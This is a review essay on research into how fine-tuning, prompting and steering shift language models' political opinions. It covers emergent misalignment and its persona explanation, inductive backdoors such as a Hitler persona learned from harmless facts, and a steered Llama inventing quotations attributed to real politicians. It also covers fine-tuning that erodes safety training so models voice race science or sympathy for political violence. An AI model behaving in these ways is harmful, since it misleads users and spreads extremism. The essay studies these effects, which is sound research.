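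Researchers collected public statements by 447 politicians and sorted them into five groups by which bills they had sponsored together. They used GPT-4o to turn the statements into questions and answers. The models also learned to rank statements by ideology, fill gaps in party manifestos and identify the subjects of bills. The researchers trained the models first on a broad side of politics and then on the exact position.

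The researchers compared a prompt that named the position, fine-tuning without such a prompt, and both together. On the Political Compass, the gap between the progressive-left and centrist versions was 2.44 points with the prompt alone and 7.38 with fine-tuning alone. Adding the prompt to the fine-tuned models didn't separate neighbouring positions any better.

Fine-tuning didn't reliably separate the progressive-left and left-wing versions either. They ended up about one point apart on the economic scale, which was not a significant difference. The models learned the broad camps much better than the distinctions within them.

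In another test, the models decided whether to co-sponsor 1,000 real bills, which gave each an ideology score comparable with those of politicians. A score counted as a good match if it was within one standard deviation of the average for real politicians in that position. Of the 15 scores (three models in five positions), 7 were good matches with the prompt alone, 7 with fine-tuning alone, and 9 with both. The average distance from the politicians fell from 1.30 standard deviations with the prompt alone to 1.04 with fine-tuning alone, and adding the prompt didn't reduce it further. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the models' stated opinions much more than their choices about legislation.

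Explicit prompts did little in this study, but a persona instruction moved Gemma 3 12B across more than 14 points of the compass. The results probably differ because Paschalides and colleagues started from base models, which had little or no training in following instructions. Their result is good evidence that fine-tuning can instil a broad ideology, but it does little to show that fine-tuning is stronger than prompting in a modern chatbot.

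### Are larger models easier to move?

Chen and colleagues compared how far fine-tuning on political text shifted GPT-2-XL (1.6 billion weights), two sizes of Llama 2, and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 shifted most and ended up furthest in the intended direction.

One problem with this comparison is that larger models often start further left. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models moved towards the libertarian left as they grew, and Debevc and colleagues found much the same in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. A model that starts further left has more room to move right and less to move left, which fits the Llama 2 results. The 13-billion-parameter version started further left than the 7-billion version, and it moved less under left-leaning training but more under right-leaning training.

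A model's starting point doesn't fully explain how fine-tuning changes it. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B started with almost the same score on race, but after the training on guns GPT-3.5 was at +0.63 and Llama at −0.02. The two models differ in their pre-training, post-training and fine-tuning settings, and probably in size, though Chen and colleagues could only assume that GPT-3.5 had more than 13 billion weights. In Paschalides and colleagues' study, the largest model, Llama 3 8B, gave the most mixed results, although it was only slightly larger than Mistral, the best performer.

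Fine-tuning may shift the politics of larger models more easily, though the evidence so far is weak. This would make sense because larger models can portray a wider range of personas, and fine-tuning may work by making one of them the default. A better test would fine-tune several sizes of one model family on the same data, then compare where their politics end up as well as how far they move.

### A released model: R1 1776

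Companies can also retrain a model to change its political answers and release the result. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reports that the AI search company Perplexity announced R1 1776 on 18 February 2025. R1 1776 is a version of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight Chinese reasoning model that often refused questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square or repeated the Chinese government's position.

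Perplexity's experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. The company then built a multilingual classifier to find user questions about them, and collected 40,000. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on factual answers that included step-by-step reasoning in the model's usual manner. This is training by imitation. The dataset had about as many examples as Rozado's, but R1 is about fifty times the size of Llama-2-13B, the largest open model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned.

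eWeek describes a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original model avoided a forecast and repeated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 analysed the financial risks, including Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks.

Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 sensitive questions, using human annotators and judge models. Its model card, *R1 1776*, describes the result as "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning were as good as before fine-tuning. The tests on sensitive questions measured how often the model evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer, not whether its answers were politically balanced. Perplexity had to choose which answers to train on, and The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* notes that the company didn't disclose their exact sources.

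The refusals were also easy to bring back. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested a smaller, 70-billion-weight version of R1 1776. At full precision it answered questions on the sensitive topics, but it refused many of them once its weights were rounded to 8 bits each to save memory. Perplexity was serving the rounded version to its customers, and had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The tendency to refuse had probably remained in the weights, with the new training only just outweighing it, since rounding can't teach a model which subjects Beijing wants it to avoid.

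## Fine-tuning on text that is not about politics

Companies are much more likely to fine-tune a chatbot on their own material, such as answers about mortgages or workplace rules, than to fine-tune it to have an ideology. Chen and colleagues found that training on one political topic can shift answers on others. If ordinary business text can also shift political answers, a company could change its chatbot's politics without noticing.

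Research on this question grew out of *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks where every answer contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or disturbing answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. This is called *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general.

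Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, say for a class on security. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the change. The change seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

### Economics, music and office policy

Graham and colleagues tested whether respectable training data can shift a model's politics in a similar way. They used a stronger model to write small sets of questions and answers:

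- 200 economics questions, with right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers in dry academic prose;
- 100 questions about musical taste, with answers from a country fan or from a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop;
- 62 practical questions on business and finance, such as how to forecast revenue, with right- and left-leaning answers;
- 50 questions on workplace HR, with answers that tend to trace individual problems to systemic causes.

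One of the economics questions is what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer is to tax consumption, with a warning that taxes on capital are costly. The left-leaning answer is to tax capital and wealth, and the balanced answer covers the trade-off between efficiency and fairness. None of the answers contains slurs or conspiracy theories, and they would pass an ordinary content filter.

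Some of these sets are closer to politics than others. Tax is a political subject even when the prose is dry, and the HR answers include positions on pronouns and compulsory office attendance. The music answers are the furthest from politics, but they also contain cultural cues. For instance, the country fan recommends children's songs with lyrics that "aren't filthy".

The researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, with four passes through the data. They then asked the copies about ten subjects the training had not covered, including criminal justice, health, the environment and history before 1900.

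### How far the answers moved

A judge model scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The shift on a topic is again the average score after fine-tuning minus the average before, so a negative shift means a move to the right. The lean score in earlier sections runs in the opposite direction on a scale twice as long, so a shift of −0.19 here corresponds roughly to +0.38 there. Graham and colleagues call the range of untrained topics with a significant shift the *breadth* of the effect.

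The table shows the average shift across the ten topics. The averages for balanced economics and for music are calculated from the published scores for each topic. The last column comes from a separate test on 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. It shows how close the model's answers were to Democrats' answers, minus how close they were to Republicans'.

| Training data | Average shift on other topics | Democratic minus Republican closeness |
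|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0 | +0.047 |
| Economics, right-leaning | −0.19 | +0.008 |
| Economics, left-leaning | +0.17 | +0.072 |
| Economics, balanced | −0.05 | +0.034 |
| Music, country fan | −0.22 | −0.058 |
| Music, pop and hip-hop fan | +0.15 | +0.076 |
| Business finance, right-leaning | −0.14 | not reported |
| Business finance, left-leaning | +0.13 | not reported |
| Workplace HR | +0.15 | not reported |

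The model fine-tuned on right-leaning economics answers moved right on all ten topics, from −0.13 on cultural taste to −0.32 on criminal justice, and the one fine-tuned on left-leaning economics answers moved left on all ten. Fifty HR answers had nearly as much effect as 200 left-leaning economics answers. Fine-tuning on a taste for country music moved the model about as far as fine-tuning on free-market economics.

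Tone also affected the results. When the researchers rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's usual friendly style without changing the content, the average rightward shift shrank to about −0.13. The leftward shift hardly changed, at about +0.16.

Mixing in other data reduced the effect. Graham and colleagues added 200 generic examples about programming, productivity and similar subjects to each set of 200 economics answers. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift (+0.10) and still leaned significantly left of the original on all ten topics. The right-leaning model's shift almost disappeared (−0.02) and remained significant on only two topics. Graham and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1 already leans left, so adding other data weakens a rightward shift more than a leftward one.

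Stopping the training earlier might help too, but the evidence is conflicting and comes from studies of emergent misalignment rather than politics. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment appeared only after a model had nearly finished learning its task. Stopping at that point eliminated it and preserved 93% of task performance on average. Betley, Warncke and colleagues concluded from their training runs that early stopping would not be a simple fix.

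### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

Perhaps the model already associates free-market economics with other conservative views, and a few examples in the prompt would bring out the same answers. To test this, Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 a system prompt containing five questions and answers from a training set. They told it to continue with the same style, perspective and values on all topics, "not just economics". They repeated this with five random selections of examples and defined *amplification* as the extra movement that fine-tuning produced:

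amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

| Examples | Test topics | Few-shot prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | Economics | −0.21 | −0.26 |
| Right-leaning economics | Ten other topics, average | −0.01 | −0.21 |
| Left-leaning economics | Economics | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Left-leaning economics | Ten other topics, average | +0.15 | +0.21 |

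The fine-tuning figures differ slightly from those in the previous table because they come from a different evaluation run.

On economics, prompting produced most of the shift in both directions. On other topics, right-leaning examples had almost no effect, while left-leaning ones produced about 70% of the effect of fine-tuning. So the claim that prompting doesn't affect other topics holds only for the right-leaning examples.

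Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as an easy way to predict the effects of fine-tuning. It would have predicted them poorly for the right-leaning set. On criminal justice, the prompt moved answers slightly to the left (+0.07), but fine-tuning moved them far to the right (−0.28).

The comparison is also uneven, because the prompt contained five examples and fine-tuning used 200. Some of the amplification may come from the larger number of examples rather than from the change in the weights. This would be easy to check, because modern models can read 200 short answers in one prompt.

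### Extreme answers

Some of the fine-tuned models went well beyond ordinary conservatism or progressivism. Graham and colleagues asked the models eight open questions of the form "What do you think about …?", most of them about ethnic and other social groups, 20 times each. The original GPT-4.1 never gave an extreme answer, but the right-leaning economics model did 28% of the time and the country-music model 51% of the time. The economics model, for example, attributed inequality between ethnic groups to inherited differences.

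The left-leaning economics model gave extreme answers to only 1% of these questions about ethnic groups, but such questions are more likely to bring out far-right views than far-left ones. On prompts meant to elicit far-left views, its answers were sympathetic to political violence.

The balanced economics model gave no extreme answers to the open questions, but it did much worse on 85 prompts designed to elicit far-right views, some of them forcefully. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model's answers scored 0.09 for extremity, and the balanced and right-leaning models both scored 0.28. In a later run with more samples, the right-leaning model scored 0.40, the balanced one 0.29 and the original 0.14. On far-left prompts, the right-leaning model scored nearly as high as the left-leaning one (0.31 and 0.37, against 0.11 for the original).

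This suggests that fine-tuning of any kind makes GPT-4.1 more willing to express extreme views when a user steers it toward them, probably because it weakens earlier safety training. The model seems to volunteer such views in reply to a neutral question only if the fine-tuning data is slanted.

### What kind of speaker would write this?

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which speaker the model imitates. The model can imitate many speakers, and the helpful assistant is only the default. Two hundred free-market answers are more likely to come from a conservative economist than from a neutral assistant, so training on them makes the model more likely to answer as that economist would, even on other subjects such as policing.

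Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, write this as a sum over possible speakers:

P(reply | question) = sum over speakers of P(reply | question, speaker) × P(speaker | question)

Before fine-tuning, the second factor depends heavily on the question. A question about software makes an engineer a likely speaker, for example, and a child's question makes a teacher likely. Fine-tuning on text by one kind of speaker raises that speaker's probability for every question, including questions unlike any in the training data.

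In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that used bird names that went out of use after the 19th century. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century, and said there were 38 American states. In another experiment, they used 90 biographical facts that match Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. Each fact was harmless and none identified him. After training, the model took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

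In one experiment, they trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when someone asked for a dish, and it began to give partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions.

Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain such results with Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. Applied to the economist,

odds of economist after training = odds before × P(data | economist) ÷ P(data | assistant)

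Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of the assistant, and the economist is 5% more likely than the assistant to give each training answer. Five answers multiply the economist's odds by 1.05⁵, or about 1.3, so the assistant is still far ahead. Two hundred answers multiply them by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, which puts the economist ahead by about 175 to 1. A slant too faint to notice in one answer can therefore outweigh the starting odds over a whole dataset. This might also be why five right-leaning examples in a prompt had so little effect outside economics. Training approximates Bayes' rule at best, so these numbers are only an illustration.

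The rule does not explain why the change spreads. A model that talks like a conservative economist about economics and like the usual assistant about everything else would fit the training data equally well. Betley, Cocola and colleagues suggest that such a split character is less likely before fine-tuning begins, because the pre-training data includes text by many people from the 19th century but by nobody who wrote like one of them only when naming birds. A split character may also require a larger change to the weights.

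That argument works better for birds than for politics. The model moved most on criminal justice, even though a model that had inferred that it was speaking as a free-market economist might be expected to move less there than on most subjects, since plenty of people favour both low taxes and lenient sentencing. Perhaps the model associates free-market answers with American conservatism as a whole. It would help to compare its shifts with the views of real people who hold the same economic opinions.

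### Evidence about the speaker explanation

The control in which users asked for insecure code supports this explanation, because it kept the code the same and changed only what the code implied about its author. The details of some political shifts also fit. The right-leaning economics model was receptive to race science written in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories, as one might expect if it were imitating a professor.

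Graham and colleagues also trained a model on 150 answers by a snobbish lover of classical music. The model moved right on personal relationships and left on the environment, and its average shift was only about −0.03. A general shift along a single left–right scale would not produce this pattern.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested a related prediction. If fine-tuning spreads by changing the default character, it should spread most when the training brings out that character. They trained 120 models to show one of four habits, such as mentioning goblins or praising the user, under 15 different system prompts. They measured how narrow each habit was:

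narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Habits that models learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under more unusual prompts often appeared only with those prompts. The less a training prompt resembled the default in the model's activations, the less the habit spread, with correlations of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. None of the habits was political. If political slant works the same way, it should spread more when a company trains on slanted text under a plain assistant prompt than under a distinctive one.

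The form of the training text seems to matter too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers generated from the same material did. This may be because a villainous answer given in the assistant's place implies more about the assistant than a story about a villain does. The difference could instead come from the phrasing of model-written text, which would matter here because a model also wrote the economics and music answers.

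One result fits the speaker explanation poorly. Graham and colleagues asked their economics models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. On the left-or-right questions, the original model chose "right" 45% of the time, compared with 49% for the model trained on right-leaning economics and 36% for the one trained on left-leaning economics. An economist's politics give no reason to prefer one turn over the other, so some of the spread may come from word associations that don't involve a speaker.

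Graham and colleagues write in their workshop slides that they do not really know the mechanism yet. I think the speaker explanation is the best one available, but so far it has mostly explained results after the fact.

### When opposite data moves a model the same way

Sports teams should be a good test of the speaker explanation, since a fan from Alabama is more likely to be conservative than one from California. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 favourite teams from the American South and another on 98 from coastal states. Terry predicted that the first would become more conservative and the second more liberal, then asked both to rate, from 0 to 9, their support for nine political positions or institutions.

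The prediction failed. Both models changed their answers considerably, but in much the same way. Each became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one. The original model had nearly always rated gay marriage 9 out of 9, but both new models occasionally rated it 1.

The models' explanations were even less consistent. When Terry asked the Southern model why it had given gay marriage a 1, it sometimes defended the score, sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right, and sometimes replied that it should have given a 9. The coastal model's explanations were often nonsense.

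Terry offers two explanations that involve no ideology. The original model usually denied having opinions, and the training may just have taught it to express some. Or the training may have damaged the model, so that its wider range of answers is noise.

A defender of the speaker explanation could reply that the data did not describe a believable speaker. Every example asked for a favourite team, and the answers named 99 different ones, including rivals, which no real fan would do. This is a fair point, but defenders could excuse any failure this way unless they specify in advance which data counts as believable. Terry's study is also small, with one model, two training runs and nine questions. It is better evidence that fine-tuning can scramble political answers than that non-political data never shifts them in a consistent direction.

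The factor analysis by Kamal and colleagues raises the same problem on a larger scale. Across 2,693 runs of the Political Compass quiz, neutral training text moved scores about as often as political text did. Random variation between training runs is an unlikely cause, since three training runs on the same scientific summaries with different random seeds gave similar scores. The result also held on a second quiz, 8 Values. Kamal and colleagues point out that people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, and they question whether such quizzes measure political bias in models at all.

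Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less consistent and more extreme while its general knowledge stays intact. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had four model families answer each question in a moral questionnaire ten times in the role of each of 100 characters. Training on ordinary secure code reduced the consistency of repeated answers by 60% on average, and training on insecure code reduced it by 75%. GPT-4o chose either end of the rating scale for 19% of answers before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Training on insecure code caused no detectable loss on a general-knowledge test.

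In the political study, Graham and colleagues report that the economics and music models scored within one percentage point of the original on school mathematics problems. That rules out severe damage, but the models could still have the kind that Costa and Vicente found.

### Telling a change of ideology from damage

The most useful control is a pair of opposed datasets that differ only in slant. Damage should affect both models alike, while a change of ideology should move them apart. If the two datasets are otherwise equally strong, half the sum of the shifts estimates what they share and half the difference estimates the effect of the slant:

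shared effect = (left-trained shift + right-trained shift) ÷ 2

slant effect = (left-trained shift − right-trained shift) ÷ 2

For GPT-4.1 and economics, the shared effect is (0.17 − 0.19) ÷ 2, or −0.01, and the slant effect is 0.18. Nearly all of the movement depended on the slant. Terry's models, by contrast, showed a large shared change and differed little from one another.

Results without an opposed dataset are much harder to interpret. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examines reward models, which score replies during post-training. Researchers trained some to prefer truthful statements, and these models favoured left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases, even with explicitly political content removed from the data. The truthfulness data may not be the cause, because all the ordinary reward models in the study also leaned left.

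In their own political experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. On 600 prompts about subjects such as healthcare and gun control, the probability of a right-leaning response rose from 0.34 to 0.47. The experiment is valuable because people wrote the training text, but it has a similar gap, with no left-leaning or neutral set of posts for comparison. The quality of the model's financial answers also fell from 1.69 to 0.77 out of 5, so we can't tell how much of the political shift came from the slant of the posts and how much from the model getting worse in general.

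Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on balanced economics answers, which had no deliberate slant, shifted the model by −0.05. Relative to that baseline, right-leaning answers shifted it by −0.14 and left-leaning ones by +0.22. What counts as balanced is a judgement, though, and Graham and colleagues suggest that an even-handed answer about economics may count as right-leaning compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers.

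Questions with no political content can reveal a general change in how a model answers or how a judge scores it. The researchers included 46 such questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the scores hardly changed. Scores did change on everyday subjects such as holidays and food, where tastes have some political associations.

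Tests without a judge address the concern, which also arose in Chen and colleagues' study, that the judge might have mistaken style for politics. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the choice of judge and on a small set of questions, and can reflect lost ability rather than misalignment. Graham and colleagues therefore had their models choose between a left-coded and a right-coded option on 159 questions, and used a simple program to count the answer letters. The right-leaning economics model chose the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced one 60% and the left-leaning one 84%. The Pew questions, which also need no judge, put the three models in the same order.

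Together, these controls are strong evidence that slanted economics answers changed GPT-4.1's political disposition. The evidence is weaker for Gemma 3 12B, the open model on which Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment. Left-leaning answers moved Gemma by +0.09 and right-leaning answers by −0.04, but balanced answers moved it further right, by −0.06.

The forced-choice test gave a different result for Gemma. The model chose the left-coded option 39% of the time before training, 21% after training on right-leaning answers, 32% after balanced ones and 46% after left-leaning ones. The right-leaning data had an effect of its own when the model had to choose, but the judge found no sign of it in free text. The left-leaning data had a clear effect on both tests.

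Gemma may also have learned the training data less thoroughly. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and measured how often they did so on others. The more a model had picked up the behaviour on the training topic, the more it showed that behaviour on other topics, and this relationship was roughly the same across models. Gemma's political shifts also grew when Graham and colleagues used a larger LoRA adapter, from −0.02 to −0.04 for right-leaning economics and from +0.06 to +0.09 for left-leaning economics. To compare Gemma and GPT-4.1 fairly, researchers would therefore first need to train both until their answers on economics had shifted equally far.

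## Inside the model: political directions and neurons

Most of the evidence for the idea that fine-tuning changes which speaker a model imitates comes from the model's answers. If the idea is right, something inside the model should distinguish conservative speakers from liberal ones, and altering it should change answers on many topics at once. Researchers can look for this in open models, whose weights anyone can download, by reading and changing the activations while the model runs.

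### Finding a direction and pushing along it

Llama 3.1 8B, which most of these studies use, processes text in 32 layers. After each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a pattern of changes to the numbers, such as raising the first a little and lowering the second a lot.

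To find a political direction, a researcher runs left-wing and right-wing texts through the model and records the activations at one layer. The simplest method subtracts the average point for one group from the average point for the other. The alternative is to train a probe, which gives each of the 4,096 numbers a weight and adjusts these weights until the weighted sum separates the two groups as well as possible. The probe's weights form a direction, w, and any text with activations h then gets a score:

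score = h · w = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

Suppose a model had only two activations and the direction was (0.6, −0.8), where positive scores indicate right-wing text. A text with activations (5, 1) would score 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, and one with activations (1, 5) would score 0.6 − 4 = −3.4.

A probe that separates the texts well shows only a correlation. It may have picked up something that goes along with politics, such as one party's fondness for numbered lists, or information that the model never uses when it writes. Steering tests for a causal effect. The researcher changes the score while the model is writing and leaves the prompt and the model's weights alone:

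amplify: h′ = h + αw

remove: h′ = h − (h · w)w

Here α sets the strength and sign of the change. In the example, adding 2w to (5, 1) gives (6.2, −0.6), which raises the score from 2.2 to 4.2. Removing the direction gives (3.68, 2.76), which scores zero. If the model's text becomes more conservative when the score goes up, the direction affects what the model writes.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) found directions of this kind for liberal and conservative perspectives, with similar perspectives lying closer together.

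### A partisan axis in Llama

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) looked for a single axis that separates the two main American parties, using 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the post-trained version, which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a probe at each of the 32 layers.

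The probes in the earliest layers did little better than chance, but by layer 14 they separated the parties well. At layer 18 the probe had an AUC of 0.945, which means it would score a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simple difference between the averages had an AUC of only 0.715 at the same layer. The model's activations seem to contain more information about party than its direct answers suggest, although the probe had the advantage of learning from labelled tweets.

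Tam then steered the model at layer 18 as it completed 150 sentence openings on contested issues. When Tam pushed it left, the model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective". When Tam pushed it right, it wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase and a specific figure for the tax increase to a Republican congressman. Tam could not find a source for this quotation or several others, which the model had apparently invented and attributed to real people from the appropriate side.

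Steering also changed answers to some questions that don't mention politics. Asked where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy hardly changed. Graham and colleagues' fine-tuned models also shifted on cultural taste, so their training may have moved the models along this axis, among other changes.

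However, some completions didn't shift in the intended direction. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it. It attacked adding seats to the Supreme Court, a policy mostly associated with Democrats, when pushed left and partly defended it when pushed right. Removing the axis didn't reliably produce neutral text. The model then wrote a bland biography of Bernie Sanders, but called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that the model's lean may be spread through its weights, that partisanship may take more than one dimension to represent, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed.

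The paper illustrates these effects with examples but doesn't count how many of the 150 completions moved as intended. The examples are good evidence that the axis affects what the model writes, but not that it reliably controls the model's politics. A random push of the same size would be a useful comparison.

The choice of direction may be part of the problem. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the simple difference between averages than the best direction for probing was. If the same holds for politics, the direction that scored 0.715 might steer Llama better than the one that scored 0.945.

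### Before and after post-training

The partisan axis could come from pre-training or from post-training. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 sentence openings. The base model's completions were often partisan, though they didn't always favor the same side. One said Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people", and another said abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct model produced balanced summaries, and its scores on the axis covered less than a quarter of the base model's range.

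Tam also analysed the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Five of the 32,768 features had clear political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy for progressive laws. Some of the five were active in the base model on a few of the 84 openings, but none was active in the Instruct model on any of them. The base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke" when Tam pushed it along the anti-Biden feature, and a moral imperative when Tam pushed it along the progressive one. The Instruct model described the programmes neutrally both times.

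Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but disconnected it from the model's output. It is plausible that the structure remained, because features found by studying the Instruct model also changed the base model's text in the expected direction. A probe trained on the base model would make this more convincing, because Tam found the axis in the Instruct model and acknowledges that the base model's scores on it may not measure partisanship.

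Pushing along the whole axis did change the Instruct model's text in the first study, so "disconnected" is probably too strong. At the same nominal strength, pushing along a single political feature moved the score at most about an eighth as far. Post-training may have weakened the connection enough to block a small push but not a large one.

### General and topic-specific neurons

Tam's axis doesn't explain why training on one topic changes answers on others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause in individual neurons, the units inside each layer that each compute one number. They studied four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights:

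1. They fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of each model on each of Chen and colleagues' six topics.
2. They ran the same questions and answers through both copies and recorded every neuron's activation at each word or fragment of the answer.
3. They scored each neuron by how much its activation differed between the two copies:

   difference score = √(average of (activation in right copy − activation in left copy)²)

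4. For each topic, they kept the 5% of neurons with the highest scores.
5. They called the neurons that appeared on all six lists *general political neurons*, and the rest of each list *topic-specific neurons*.

About 4.35% of all neurons were general and about 0.65% were topic-specific. These add up to 5% because the researchers chose that cut-off, so the total doesn't measure how much of the model deals with politics. The main finding is that about 87% of the neurons on each list were on all six lists. If the lists were random and independent, only about one in 64 million of the model's neurons would be on all six.

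Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether these neurons affect answers. They recorded the neurons' activations in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted them into the original while it wrote, leaving its other neurons unchanged. Patching the general neurons moved answers to the right across the topics, while patching the topic-specific ones mainly moved answers on their own topic, with small changes elsewhere.

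This fits the idea of a general political variable with smaller adjustments for each topic, but some neurons may simply have large, variable activations in any text, or change a lot under any fine-tuning. Those neurons would reach the top of all six lists whatever the training was about. The difference score doesn't correct for this. Patching doesn't rule it out either, because copying the neurons that differ most between two models should make one write more like the other. A good control would be to repeat the procedure with copies trained to write formally and informally, and see whether the same neurons rank highest.

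The last experiment tried to stop the spread. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on right-leaning answers again, but froze the general neurons so that training could not update their weights. They measured cross-topic generalisation by the typical size of the shift on the five topics outside the training data:

cross-topic shift = √(average of squared shifts on the other five topics)

The underlying scores run from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). The table averages the published results over the six training topics.

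| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | General neurons frozen | Random neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Freezing random neurons didn't help, so the choice of neurons matters. The models still moved right on the topic they were trained on, and their answers changed little in quality on simple checks of grammar and relevance. Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of 20%, which for three of the four models matches a fall of about 0.20 points on the scale. As a share of the original cross-topic shift, the reduction was larger, between 33% and 40%.

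That still leaves about two thirds of the shift. One reason may be that freezing a neuron's weights doesn't freeze its activation. Training can still change the earlier parts of the network that feed into the general neurons, and so push them to the right indirectly.

Freezing more neurons made the results worse. When the researchers raised the cut-off from 5% to 25%, the average cross-topic shift in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.42 to 0.58, close to the level with nothing frozen. They attributed this to separating general from topic-specific neurons less precisely. But the larger frozen set should contain all the neurons in the smaller one, so if those neurons were the main route by which politics spreads between topics, freezing the larger set should have worked at least as well. Perhaps training makes bigger changes elsewhere when so much of the network is frozen.

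This test, like Chen and colleagues', pressed the models to take a side. Its prompt asked for "a leaning perspective", and the judge could label an answer only as left or right.

### One axis or several?

A single axis describes politics only crudely, particularly outside the United States. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested models on the Political Compass in 14 languages, but its steering experiment covered only Llama 3.1 8B in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The researchers used English texts to find a liberal–conservative direction in each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They then shifted the outputs of the 256 heads (a quarter of the total) that best distinguished the two sides along these directions.

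In English, steering moved the model's position on the compass as intended under all 11 phrasings of the prompt. The directions from English texts also worked in the other four languages, which suggests that the model's representation of politics is partly independent of language. But steering sometimes damaged the answers. At one strength, steering in the liberal direction raised the average number of unusable answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8, which makes any shift in the Turkish score less meaningful. The English average stayed below 2.

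Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, divided politics into four dimensions:

- economic, from equality to markets;
- diplomatic, from global cooperation to the nation;
- civil, from liberty to authority;
- social, from progress to tradition.

The researchers had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, then used these statements to find a direction for each political dimension in eight small open models. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing position, had a similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. By layer 28 the similarity was −0.17, so the model seems to separate the dimensions only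 in its later layers.

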